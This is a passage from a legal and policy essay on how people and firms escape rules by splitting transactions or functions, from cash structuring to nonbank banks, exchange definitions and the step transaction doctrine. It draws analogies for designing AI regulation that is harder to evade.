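| Deposits a shop's takings of about $9,000 every Friday, as it earns them | No | No |

The offence covers transactions of "any amount", but only when there is a report to evade. A Senate committee explained in 1986 that someone who split $2,000 into four deposits of $500 would not be liable, because the whole sum would not have needed a report either.

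Prosecutors have to prove that someone split the cash to avoid a report, usually without a confession. The $10,000 threshold helps them because it is public, so people avoiding it tend to leave a pattern of amounts just below it. For example, someone with $76,000 in cash has no obvious reason to divide it into eight sums of $9,500 except to keep each one under $10,000.

### Ratzlaf v. United States

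That example comes from the leading case on what a person must have known to be guilty of structuring. On 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at the High Sierra Casino in Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back on the last day with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque for the whole debt without a report. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks.

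The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to report large cash transactions too. He bought cheques for $9,500 each from different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt with them. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each, but they cancelled the purchase when staff told them that two cheques would mean a report. The aggregation rule thus prevented splitting within a bank but not across banks. Over the following weeks, Ratzlaf gave cash to three other people to buy more cheques.

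Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee with structuring. Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the reports. The trial judge told the jury that this was enough to convict him and that the government did not have to prove he knew splitting was illegal. The jury convicted him, the judge fined him and sent him to prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence.

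In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion rested on the word "willfully". Section 5324 banned structuring for the purpose of evading a report, but the penalty, in a different section, applied only to a person "willfully violating" the ban. Ginsburg reasoned that "willfully" would add nothing if the purpose of evasion were enough for a conviction, and that judges should be especially reluctant to ignore a word that defines a crime. Appeal courts had already read "willfully" in the same penalty section to require an intent to disobey the law when it applied to other reporting duties, and she concluded that it must mean the same for structuring. The government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew that splitting the cash was itself unlawful.

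The government replied that ordinary people do not split cash innocently, so anyone who does it must know it is wrong. Ginsburg answered with examples. The owner of a small business might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce her chance of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide savings from a former spouse. In 1873, the Court had accepted that a man who owed $20 could lawfully write two cheques for $10 to avoid a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more. Many taxpayers still gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, so that each gift fell within a different year's tax-free allowance.

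Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought the purpose element already protected the innocent. A shop owner with a real business reason for frequent deposits was not trying to evade a report, and anyone who was trying to must already have known that the law regulated large cash transactions. He also rejected the comparison with tax, because people who arrange their affairs around tax law's many thresholds and yearly limits do not defeat its purpose, while someone who evades a cash report deprives the government of the information Congress wanted.

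Blackmun also had a good explanation for the earlier cases. Under the other reporting provisions, the person who fails to file is the one with the duty to file, so if they know about the duty, they also know that ignoring it is illegal. But in structuring, the bank has the duty and the customer splits the cash, so the customer can know about the bank's duty without knowing that splitting is illegal. Ten federal appeal courts had already read the law as Blackmun did, and only one had disagreed.

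Blackmun warned that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer what defendants knew from what they did. In the short run, Blackmun's prediction was more accurate. Investigators had not gathered evidence of whether suspects knew that splitting was illegal, and prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, according to the Justice Department. Courts also applied the ruling to old cases, and people who had already been convicted began to challenge their convictions.

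Congress changed the law on 23 September 1994, eight months after the decision. It gave section 5324 its own criminal penalty, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant split the cash, knew that banks must report sums over $10,000 and meant to avoid a report. They do not have to prove that the defendant knew about the law against splitting.

The majority's reading of the statute was defensible, and the dissent better explained how such a crime works. If defendants could escape by not knowing of the ban on evasion, the ban would mostly catch people whose lawyers had told them about it. But Ginsburg's example of the shop owner remained a problem for the dissent's view, and the 1994 amendment removed the knowledge requirement that would have protected her.

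### Seizures from small businesses

Twenty years later, federal agents were taking money from many people like her. The government can take ownership of any property involved in structuring, a process called forfeiture. In a civil forfeiture, the case is against the property, so the government does not need to convict anyone. An agent needs only probable cause to get a seizure warrant. To keep the money, the government must then show that the owner more likely than not structured it.

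*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reports an audit of these seizures by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). IRS criminal investigators enforce the structuring law. The auditors drew a random sample of 306 from the 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had made civil seizures, mainly for structuring. They dropped five that did not belong and 23 in which they could not tell where the money had come from, leaving 278.

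In 252 of the 278 cases (91%), they found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had used it for crime, apart from the alleged structuring. Another 23 cases were unclear, and if all of them had involved crime, the share would have been 84%. Most of the 252 involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, shops and petrol stations. Investigators established tax offences in only 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government seized and kept $17.1 million.

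According to the auditors, one likely reason for this was that some federal prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which agents spotted a pattern of deposits, took the money and negotiated a settlement before moving on to the next case. Investigators usually interviewed the owners only after the seizure, often on the same day and before the owners knew about it, and used the answers to establish what the owners had known and intended. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had considered the explanations. Only one of the 252 cases reached a judgment, which the owner won because the government had filed its claim too late.

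State, local and other federal agencies that joined an investigation could ask for a share of the forfeited assets. By September 2015, they had been approved to receive $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in civil structuring cases since the start of the 2012 financial year. The audit does not establish that the prospect of a share influenced which cases investigators chose.

The 91% figure covers civil seizures, not prosecutions, so it does not measure how many people who structure cash are criminals. The auditors thought many of the deposit patterns were compelling and might point to unproven tax avoidance, and structuring can be illegal even when the money comes from a lawful business. The finding is about how investigators used the law. Congress wrote the offence to help catch money launderers, and the IRS's manual described the seizure programme as a way to break up criminal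 enterprises, but in practice a pattern of deposits just below $10,000 was much easier to find than a criminal enterprise.

In October 2014, the month the New York Times reported on the seizures, the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances that a senior official had to approve. The Justice Department announced a similar change in March 2015. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in the 2014 financial year to 22 in 2015, although it had already been falling. The IRS later wrote to owners whose money it had taken and invited them to ask for it back.

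Congress put much of the policy into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or someone split it to conceal a different crime. Owners also gained a right to a prompt court hearing. The Act did not change the criminal offence, so a shop owner who splits legally earned cash to avoid a report can still go to prison.

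### Suspicion and shared information

Adding up transactions and bringing criminal charges do little unless someone notices the splitting, so the law also relies on a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report. A bank must file one on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The threshold for money services businesses is generally $2,000. The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed.

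These reports fill part of the gap between the other two devices. A bank that sees $9,000 arrive every day for two weeks has no currency report to file, since no day's total passes $10,000. But it can report the pattern as suspicious, and investigators can then look into the purpose of the deposits. Many of the seizures also began this way. Teams of investigators picked cases from reports that banks had filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, so a bank's suspicion could lead to a seizure before anyone had asked the customer for an explanation.

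A customer who goes to eight banks on one afternoon may not look suspicious to any of them. Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, provides two ways to combine the banks' information. Law enforcement agencies can ask FinCEN to send a suspect's name to banks across the country, which then search their records for accounts and transactions. Banks that have registered with FinCEN may also share information with one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and are protected from lawsuits for doing so. This second route is voluntary and requires an initial suspicion, which a single cheque for $9,500 may not raise.

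The system therefore misses some illicit transactions, and FinCEN accepts this. In April 2026, it proposed new rules for banks' programmes against money laundering and acknowledged that a bank cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) reports. American Banker's *Senate Republicans propose raising SAR threshold to $30K* notes that FinCEN had also issued guidance to reduce the work of filing suspicious activity reports. More reports would catch more splitting, but each one takes a bank time and puts a customer under suspicion.

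### What the cash rules depend on

The cash rules work as well as they do because banking has a common unit, a numerical threshold, a time window, an identified person and an intermediary that can report. AI services lack some of these features and have others only in part.

Money has a common unit, so a bank can add two $6,000 deposits to get $12,000 without asking what either was for. Calls to AI services can't be added this way, because a call that translates a letter and a call that chooses a supplier have no meaningful total. Computation could serve as a unit, and Aguirre's proposed caps use it, but it measures how much work the computers did, not whether a person approved the results. Over several years, the invoice workflow could easily use more computation than the single operator uses in a month.

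Without a suitable unit, a lawmaker cannot set a number that separates the two. A limit on calls or running time would be easy to write, but it would catch the invoice workflow and miss a short, dangerous run. The sample rule sets no number, so nobody can stay just below it, but investigators also lose the pattern of amounts just under the limit that helped to expose people like Ratzlaf.

The law adds up cash transactions over one business day. A lawmaker could set a time window for AI services too, but a daily count would reset each night while an agent loop kept its stored state.

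Banks must know who their customers are. A provider that sells AI services through paid accounts generally knows which account made a call, but it may not know who is directing several accounts at once. In the contract group, the calls also come from several firms' accounts.

Finally, the bank stands between the customer and the financial system and can file the report. A company that hosts a model is in a similar position, if the law gives it something to report. An operator who runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no such company in between. Cryptocurrency raises the same difficulty, because people can hold it in digital wallets that no financial institution controls. In 2020, FinCEN proposed that banks and money services businesses report transactions with such wallets that totalled more than $10,000 in 24 hours. It withdrew the plan in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's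 *Bitcoin Holds Above $85,000 As Treasury Drops Wallet Reporting Plan*. The plan would not have covered payments between two of these wallets.

The purpose element carries over to AI best because it can apply across any number of services, firms and days without anyone having to calculate a total. FinCEN's test for commonly owned companies also carries over, because shared staff and money could show that a group linked by contracts is one operator. But developers routinely build software from separate services for ordinary engineering reasons, so a prosecutor would need stronger evidence of evasion than the splitting itself.

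## What happened when firms split the functions that defined a bank or an exchange?

People split cash to stay under a legal threshold. Other laws apply only to businesses that combine certain activities, so a firm can avoid them by giving up one activity or leaving it to someone else. In the 1980s, American retailers, stockbrokers and insurers did this to own banks that were not legally "banks". The Federal Reserve tried to bring these banks under its rules, but the Supreme Court stopped it. Congress then closed most of the loophole.

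### Why the word "bank" mattered

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company that controls a bank must register with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which supervises the whole group and restricts its other business mostly to activities closely related to banking. Congress feared that a few groups would control most lending to businesses, and that holding companies would get round the limits on banking across state lines. It also wanted to keep banking apart from commerce, since a manufacturer that owned a bank could use it to favour its affiliates and turn away their competitors. The Act's main target was Transamerica, which owned banks in several western states as well as insurers, a fish packer and a taxi business.

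A company avoids all these restrictions if the institution it controls is not a "bank". *That Which We Call a Bank* (Omarova and Tahyar, 2011), a history of the Act by a law professor and a banking lawyer, traces three changes Congress made to the definition.

### Adding requirements to the definition

The 1956 Act defined a bank by its charter, the licence under which it operates, as "any national banking association or any State bank, savings bank, or trust company". The test was easy to apply, but it covered institutions that nobody had meant to regulate, such as industrial banks, which were small lenders serving factory workers whom ordinary banks turned away. A Federal Reserve official told Congress that the Act covered industrial banks but that there was no policy reason for this.

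In 1966, Congress narrowed the definition of a bank to require that depositors have "a legal right to withdraw on demand". Industrial banks usually repaid their customers on demand but were not legally obliged to, so they no longer counted as banks. Savings banks no longer counted either, nor did trust companies that took no deposits. Because Congress used a general description instead of exempting these types by name, any other institution whose depositors lacked that right could also escape the definition.

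The next amendment began as an effort to close a different gap, the 1956 Act's exemption for companies that controlled only one bank. At the time there were few of these companies, mostly local businesses that owned a local bank, and exempting them helped win votes for the law. In the late 1960s, large banks began to set up their own one-bank holding companies to move into insurance, property and other fields. By the end of 1969, there were more than 890 one-bank holding companies, and their banks held about 43% of all deposits in insured commercial banks.

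Congress brought these companies under the Act in 1970. The same law narrowed the definition of a bank, which now had to be in the business of making commercial loans (loans to businesses) as well as take demand deposits. The change was meant to help the Boston Safe Deposit and Trust Company, which managed money for wealthy clients and made no commercial loans. The Federal Reserve did not object, and told a Senate committee that the wording would probably affect only that institution.

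| Year | Which institutions counted as banks | How an owner could stay outside the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Those with a bank, savings bank or trust company charter | Control only one bank |
| 1966 | Those whose depositors had a legal right to withdraw on demand | Control only one bank, or keep a right to delay withdrawals |
| 1970 | Those that took such deposits and also made commercial loans | Keep a right to delay withdrawals, or make no commercial loans |
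| 1987 | Those with federal deposit insurance, and any others that took deposits payable on demand or by cheque and made commercial loans | Use a type of institution that the Act exempts |

### Banks that gave up one function

Few companies used the 1970 gap at first. Then interest rates rose sharply, computers made it easier to offer financial services across the country, and companies outside banking wanted access to deposits. Deposits are a cheap source of funding because savers accept lower interest when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, guarantees their money up to a limit.

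A company could raise insured deposits through a bank without becoming a bank holding company if the bank stopped either taking demand deposits or making commercial loans, because the law defined a bank as an institution that did both. Such an institution became known as a "nonbank bank", though it had a bank charter and FDIC insurance. Most nonbank banks took demand deposits and lent to consumers but made no commercial loans. Their owners included the retailers Sears and J.C. Penney, the broker Merrill Lynch, the insurer Aetna and the conglomerate Gulf & Western. Deposits at the Sears nonbank bank grew from $27 million to $1.05 billion within a year. By 1987, there were more than 200 nonbank banks and more than 200 applications pending. Bank holding companies also set them up to take deposits in states where they could not own a full bank.

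Some institutions gave up very little to avoid being classed as banks. A NOW account (short for "negotiable order of withdrawal") works like an ordinary current account, including for writing cheques. Institutions almost never require notice before a withdrawal, but they keep the right to do so, which means the customer has no legal right to the money on demand. An institution that offered only NOW accounts could therefore lend to businesses as freely as any bank without legally being one.

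The other requirement was almost as easy to avoid. A nonbank bank could fund a company by buying its commercial paper, which is short-term debt sold to investors, instead of lending to the company directly.

### The Federal Reserve's attempt to close the gap

The Federal Reserve first refused applications to set up nonbank banks, and companies took it to court. In 1984, its Board rewrote the definitions in its own regulations. Demand deposits would include any deposit payable on demand "as a matter of practice", which covered NOW accounts. Commercial loans would include purchases of commercial paper and similar investments, as well as any loan except one to an individual for personal, family, household or charitable purposes. The Board had to widen both terms because an institution counted as a bank only if it both accepted demand deposits and made commercial loans.

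The Board gave three reasons for its new definitions. Nonbank banks offered the same services as banks without the same restrictions, which was unfair to their competitors. They also mixed banking with commerce and allowed groups to spread across state lines without the states' permission. These were good reasons to change the law, but companies sued, arguing that the Board had no power to change it, and a federal appeals court threw out the definitions.

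### *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial* (1986)

The Federal Reserve appealed to the Supreme Court. Sears and the United States, represented by its Acting Solicitor General, each filed a brief against the Federal Reserve. On 22 January 1986, the Court ruled against the Federal Reserve. No justice dissented, and one took no part.

In his opinion, published on FindLaw, Chief Justice Warren Burger found the question of deposits simple. Congress had written "legal right", and "no amount of agency expertise" could make those words mean a right that existed only in practice. The institution, not the depositor, had the final say over when the money in a NOW account was available.

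The history of the definition supports him. Before 1966, industrial banks repaid deposits on demand in practice, and Congress adopted the words "legal right" partly to exclude them. The Board's rule would have restored much of the test that Congress had abandoned.

To define "commercial loan," Burger relied on how people in finance used the term. They used it for loans negotiated directly between a bank and a business customer, as distinct from purchases on the open market. The Board had described commercial paper as a "substitute" for a commercial loan, which implied that it was something else. The Board's decisions in the 1970s had also excluded open-market purchases from the term. In one of them, it had said that it was up to Congress to decide whether institutions that resembled banks should be treated as banks.

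The Board also argued that Congress had added the second requirement to exempt one Boston company. Burger replied that Congress had used general words, which exempted every institution that made no commercial loans.

The Board's broadest argument was that the Act plainly aimed to regulate institutions "functionally equivalent" to banks, and that a court should not read the definition in a way that defeated this aim. Burger agreed that there were good arguments for regulating such institutions. But Congress had listed particular transactions instead of writing a test of functional equivalence, and the Board could not replace that list with the test it preferred.

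The Act allowed the Board to issue regulations to carry out the Act's purposes and "prevent evasions thereof", and the Board claimed that this power covered nonbank banks. Burger answered in a footnote that the power let the Board police conduct within the Act's boundaries but not change them. On this reading, a general power to prevent evasion does not help a regulator against a firm that has moved outside the definition, as a careful evader would try to do.

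The ruling rested on clear words in one statute, so it does not stop Congress from giving an agency a functional test. An agency would find it harder today to create one without Congress. In 1986, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the Federal Reserve lost because the Court thought this statute was clear. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what unclear statutes mean.

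### The 1987 repair

Congress acted a year later, in the Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987. The law's main purpose was to refinance the fund that insured deposits at savings and loan associations, and Congress treated the section on nonbank banks as a stopgap after failing to agree on wider reform.

The current definition of a bank, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, covers any institution the FDIC insures, whatever it does. It also covers any institution that makes commercial loans and takes either demand deposits or deposits that customers can withdraw by cheque or similar means to pay other people. Congress's wording on cheques covers NOW accounts, which the Board had failed to cover by regulation.

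Insurance was a good test because companies had set up nonbank banks largely to get cheap insured deposits, and a company could not escape the new definition without losing those deposits. A retailer, by contrast, would lose little by giving up commercial lending, which it had never wanted to do.

The new test did not apply to everyone. Companies that already controlled nonbank banks on 5 March 1987 could keep them, subject to limits. Congress also had to exempt several kinds of insured institution, including credit unions, savings associations and certain trust companies. Some of the exemptions are narrow. A credit card bank, for example, qualifies only if it does nothing except credit card business, has only one office that takes deposits and accepts no savings deposit under $100,000.

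The exemption for industrial banks, also called industrial loan companies, is much wider. The state that charters the bank must have had a law in force or before its legislature on 5 March 1987 requiring such banks to get FDIC insurance. The bank must also meet one of three conditions. A new bank of any size can qualify, and still make commercial loans, if it does not accept demand deposits that customers can withdraw by cheque. The Act's general definition of a bank also counts other deposits that customers can withdraw by cheque, but that condition allows them, so an industrial bank can still use the technicality at the centre of the Dimension case to offer NOW accounts.

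### Industrial banks today

In 2005, Walmart applied to open an industrial bank. Banks and rival retailers protested, and the FDIC delayed applications and then stopped accepting new ones from commercial owners for a time. It approved no applications between 2008 and 2020, when it approved Square's and Nelnet's. It approved Thrivent's in 2024.

Since January 2026, the FDIC has conditionally approved industrial banks for Ford, General Motors, the investment firm Edward Jones and the carmaker Stellantis, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026). All four banks are in Utah. The Ford and GM banks will take deposits from the public and use them mainly to buy car loans from dealers. Ford and GM can keep making cars because owning these banks does not make them bank holding companies.

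Other companies have tried to follow. Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, applied in Utah in July 2026 (Pizzolato 2026, *Klarna seeks a bank license to directly rival US institutions*). The online lender Upgrade has applied in Nevada (The Paypers, *Upgrade applies to establish industrial bank*). Nissan withdrew its application in August after a difficult financial year (Sanneh 2026, *Nissan pulls ILC application*).

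Critics have also repeated the old objections. Newsmax's *FDIC Clears Way for Ford, GM to Set up Industrial Banks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a 2022 complaint from the Independent Community Bankers of America that Ford's bank would "skirt regulatory oversight". The Independent's *Car companies can now operate their own banks* reports that Thomas Hoenig, a former vice chairman of the FDIC, said banking and commerce are separate to avoid conflicts of interest. Supporters reply that the banks will bring more competition and cheaper credit. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC approves deposit insurance applications for Ford, GM industrial banks* (2026) reports that officials under President Biden proposed a rule to tighten applications but never finished it.

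Ford and GM are using an exemption that Congress wrote deliberately, so it is unfair to say they are evading the Act. The FDIC also has another way to supervise such owners, because no industrial bank can take insured deposits without its approval. Its rules make that approval conditional on promises from the parent company. The parent must let the FDIC examine it and its subsidiaries, file yearly reports, hold fewer than half the seats on the bank's board and supply capital when the bank needs it. Stellantis Bank must also keep capital worth at least 15% of its assets (FDIC, 2026). But Goodwin points out that the conditions in these recent approvals do not limit the parent's other business. The FDIC can therefore make the bank safer, but it does not separate banking from commerce.

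### The SEC's wider definition of an exchange

A similar gap exists in the law on stock exchanges. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines an exchange as "any organization, association, or group of persons" that provides a marketplace or facilities for bringing together buyers and sellers of securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) narrowed this definition in its Rule 3b-16. Under the rule, a system counts as an exchange only if it brings together the orders of many buyers and sellers and uses set methods by which those orders interact and the parties agree to trade.

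An order is a firm commitment to buy or sell. A system can avoid the rule if its users only signal that they might be willing to trade and then settle the terms through structured messages, such as price requests to several dealers. Buyers and sellers still find each other and trade much as they would on an exchange, so the system, like a NOW account, leaves out a legal commitment but keeps most of the function.

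In March 2022, the SEC proposed widening the rule to cover systems that "offer the use of non-firm trading interest and communication protocols" (*Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, 2025). Non-firm trading interest is a signal that someone may want to trade, without a commitment to do so. A communication protocol is a set way for users to exchange such signals. The SEC reopened the proposal for public comment in May 2022 and again in May 2023, the second time with added information about how it would apply to cryptocurrency trading.

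Many cryptocurrency markets have no single operator. Suppose one team writes a trading program and publishes it on a blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain. A company runs the website most customers use to reach the program, and holders of a special token vote on the fees. Each can say it does not run an exchange, because none of them does everything an exchange does.

The SEC had an answer in the 1934 Act, which already allowed a "group of persons" to make up one exchange. The 2023 material discussed treating separate participants as a group when they acted together or shared control of the market. The programmers, the website company and the largest token holders might then all have shared the duty to register and comply with the rules. The same approach would suit the contract group, whose members also each do only part of the work.

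Cryptocurrency developers and their supporters objected strongly. A programmer who publishes code that anyone can run may be unable to change it, stop a trade or find out who is trading, so the law would give that person duties that only an operator could carry out. Some critics also argued that publishing code is a form of speech and that requiring programmers to register first would violate the First Amendment. Others complained that "communication protocols" was so vague that it might cover ordinary messaging software.

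The objection about control is persuasive for someone who published a program and then stopped working on it, but much weaker for a company that runs the website, chooses which assets to list and collects a fee. A test of shared control could distinguish the two if the SEC applied it strictly. A test of acting together is looser, because people who build compatible software routinely cooperate without any of them being in charge.

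The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others, before any court had ruled on the question. It said only that it no longer intended to issue final rules on them and would publish a new proposal if it returned to any of the subjects. The SEC's page on the rule, *Amendments Regarding the Definition of "Exchange" and Alternative Trading Systems* (2025), repeats this statement. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers*, a law firm's note, links the withdrawals to the new chairman's promise to Congress to return rulemaking to "regular order". The SEC did not say whether it thought the wider definition was unlawful or only unwise.

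The SEC started from a stronger legal position than the Federal Reserve had in 1984. The Board could not remove the narrow wording in the banking case because it was in the statute. The narrow wording about exchanges was in the SEC's own rule, and the statute behind it was broad. The SEC's difficulty was that the statute's broad wording might cover people who had no control over the market.

### Why several requirements make a rule easier to escape

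These cases share a logic. Suppose a law applies only to businesses that have all of *n* features, and giving up feature *i* would cost a firm cᵢ. The firm can escape the law by giving up the cheapest feature, at a cost of min(c₁, …, cₙ). Adding another required feature can lower this minimum but never raise it. For Sears, the cheapest feature to give up in the 1970 definition was commercial lending, at a cost close to zero.

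A law with alternative tests has the opposite effect. To escape the 1987 definition, an institution would have to give up its insurance and either its deposits or its commercial loans. That would cost it c(insurance) + min(c(deposits), c(loans)), which is at least the value of the insurance to it.

Lawmakers add requirements to a definition for a good reason, to leave harmless businesses alone. The 1956 test had covered small lenders by accident. When Congress returned to a broad test in 1987, it had to protect such institutions with a list of exemptions, and commercial companies now use one of those exemptions to own banks. A broad definition moves some of the difficulty into the exemptions, although those are easier to see and to amend one at a time.

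Aguirre's strictest controls apply only to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a developer would look for the property that is easiest to give up. That would often be autonomy, but Aguirre already counts a system as autonomous if it can easily be made so. Evasion by splitting up generality is harder to prevent, because a customer could connect ten expert services that each cover one field and have all three properties again. Aguirre's liability rule would cover that customer only if a court treated the ten services as one system. His scheme is still harder to evade than the 1970 definition of a bank, because a system with only two of the properties would face lighter controls instead of none. But developers would still have a reason to split their systems to get the lighter controls.

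For AI, the most useful part of the banking law is the test Congress chose in 1987, which tied the rule to the benefit that owners wanted to keep. An operator of an autonomous agent wants the system to act without waiting for a person, so a ban should depend mainly on whether it can do so, with few other requirements. The ban should also depend on what happens in practice, because an operator could keep a right to approve every action and almost never use it, much as banks do with NOW accounts. The words "group of persons" could help cover the contract group if the law also required shared control. The FDIC's power to set conditions carries over less well, since an AI operator needs no government insurance.

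## When does the law treat a series of lawful steps as one act?

The Supreme Court refused to let the Federal Reserve treat a nonbank bank as a bank just because it worked like one. But the Court has looked past legal form in tax cases since the 1930s. US judges can treat several lawful transactions as one for tax purposes under the step transaction doctrine. Securities regulators have a similar rule for sales of shares, and the United Kingdom has had a statute against abusive tax schemes since 2013.

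### *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935)

In 1928, Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had simply given her the shares, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. But the Revenue Act of 1928 let people receive shares tax-free as part of a corporate "reorganization". The Act defined that term to include any transfer of assets from one company to a second company controlled by the first company's shareholders.

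On 18 September, Gregory set up the Averill Corporation. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its shares to her. On 24 September, Averill dissolved and passed the Monitor shares to her. She sold them at once for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, on which she owed much less tax than she would have on a dividend. Averill existed for six days and did no other business.

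The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the government's demand for the higher tax. Justice George Sutherland accepted that the transfer fit the definition's wording and that anyone may reduce their taxes by lawful means. He therefore put Gregory's motive aside and asked whether she had done what the statute meant. A reorganization had to concern a company's business, and this one did not. He called it "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance".

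This seems hard to reconcile with the *Dimension* decision of 1986, in which the Court held the Federal Reserve to the exact words of the banking law. One difference is that the nonbank banks had given up a function, while Averill never had a function at all. A judge can disregard an empty step without rewriting the statute, but usually not a real change.

### Three tests for joining steps

Later courts built the step transaction doctrine on Gregory's case. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a typical taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. A court may ignore those stops or rearrange them. Judges have used three tests to tell unnecessary stops from real ones.

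Under the **binding commitment** test, a court joins two steps only if the parties had already bound themselves to the second when they took the first. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone, a subsidiary of AT&T, moved its business in three states into a new company, Northwest. It then let its shareholders buy Northwest shares cheaply, about 57% in 1961 and the remaining 43% in 1963. The Gordons, who were Pacific shareholders, paid $16 a share for stock worth about $26.

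The discount would have been tax-free if "the distribution" had included at least 80% of Northwest. The shareholders therefore wanted the two sales treated as one, but the government opposed this and won. Pacific had said that it expected to sell the rest within about three years, but it had not promised any amount, date or price. Justice John Harlan reasoned that because people pay tax year by year, the tax on a sale in 1961 could not depend indefinitely on what Pacific might do later.

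Under the **end result** test, a court joins steps that the parties intended from the outset as parts of one plan. A leading case is *King Enterprises, Inc. v. United States* (1969), decided by the U.S. Court of Claims. In 1959, the juice producer Minute Maid bought the instant-coffee maker Tenco from its 11 shareholders, paying mostly in its own shares and partly in cash and promissory notes. It merged Tenco into itself the next spring. King, one of the sellers, argued that the purchase and the merger were a single reorganization, so the Minute Maid shares it received were tax-free.

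The government replied that nothing had bound Minute Maid to carry out the merger. The court thought such a requirement would make the doctrine useless, because taxpayers could avoid the doctrine by leaving later steps out of their contracts. It read the *Gordon* rule as limited to the kind of distribution in that case.

King still had to show that Minute Maid had planned the merger, and no document from before the purchase recorded such a plan. But Minute Maid's general counsel had long wanted to merge the company's subsidiaries to save money, and had discussed the idea with its president before the deal. The court also found it hard to believe that experienced businessmen had arranged a multimillion-dollar purchase without considering the tax. It inferred the plan, treated the steps as one transaction and ordered a refund.

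Under the **mutual interdependence** test, a court asks whether the first step would have been "fruitless" if the parties had not completed the series. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it in *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc. v. United States* (1991). A grocery group had paid $11.7 million for a holding company called Weston, whose assets were now valued at only $9.4 million. If the group dissolved Weston and took the assets, it could not deduct the loss, because the tax code denies the deduction to a parent that owns at least 80% of the company it dissolves.

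Thomas Elder, who managed one of Weston's stores, wanted to buy that store. The group merged all of Weston into a company he had formed, in return for $300,000 in cash and a promissory note for about $9 million, and immediately bought back everything except the store. It then claimed to have sold Weston at a loss of $2.35 million.

The agreements showed how closely the steps depended on each other. The merger agreement would end automatically if the buy-back agreement did. The buy-back agreement referred to the merger agreement instead of listing the assets, which were worth over $9 million. Both took effect on the same day. Once the judges set aside the steps that cancelled each other out, Elder had bought one store for $300,000 and the group had dissolved Weston, so the group could not deduct the loss. The judges added that a genuine business reason would not have prevented them from treating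 the steps as one.

The Tenth Circuit declined to use the end-result test, because the 80% rule sets specific conditions that a company may legitimately plan around. In 1956, another court had let a company avoid an older version of the rule by selling 20 shares and giving two to charity, because the new owners truly owned them.

The interdependence test can also favour the taxpayer. In the U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, the government tried to treat three sales of land to a conservation group as one. The buyer held a separate option on each parcel and could exercise any of them alone, depending on how much money Congress provided. The court treated the sales as separate.

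### One deal under all three tests

The three tests can lead to different results for the same deal. Suppose a country charges a $100,000 tax on any sale of 80% or more of a company. Ann buys 50% of Ben's bakery company in January and another 40% in December. The January contract covers only the first purchase, but their emails show that she and Ben planned from the start for her to own 90%.

Under the binding commitment test, these are two sales, because neither Ann nor Ben had to go through with the second. Under the end-result test, they are one sale of 90% and Ben owes the tax. Under the interdependence test, they are separate again, since half of a profitable bakery was worth buying on its own. Small changes to the facts produce other combinations:

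| Version of the deal | Binding commitment | End result | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Two sales | One sale | Two sales |
| The January contract also requires the December purchase | One sale | One sale | Two sales |
| Ann's January shares carry no votes or profits unless she buys the rest, which she need not do | Two sales | One sale | One sale |
| Ben never thought of selling more until he fell ill in November | Two sales | Two sales | Two sales |

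Ben's tax may therefore depend on which test the judge picks. The Court of Claims said in *King* that no test fits every case, and quoted a suggestion that there may be several rules, depending on which part of the tax code applies. The Tenth Circuit says the binding commitment test is now rare, but the other two remain in common use and can conflict.

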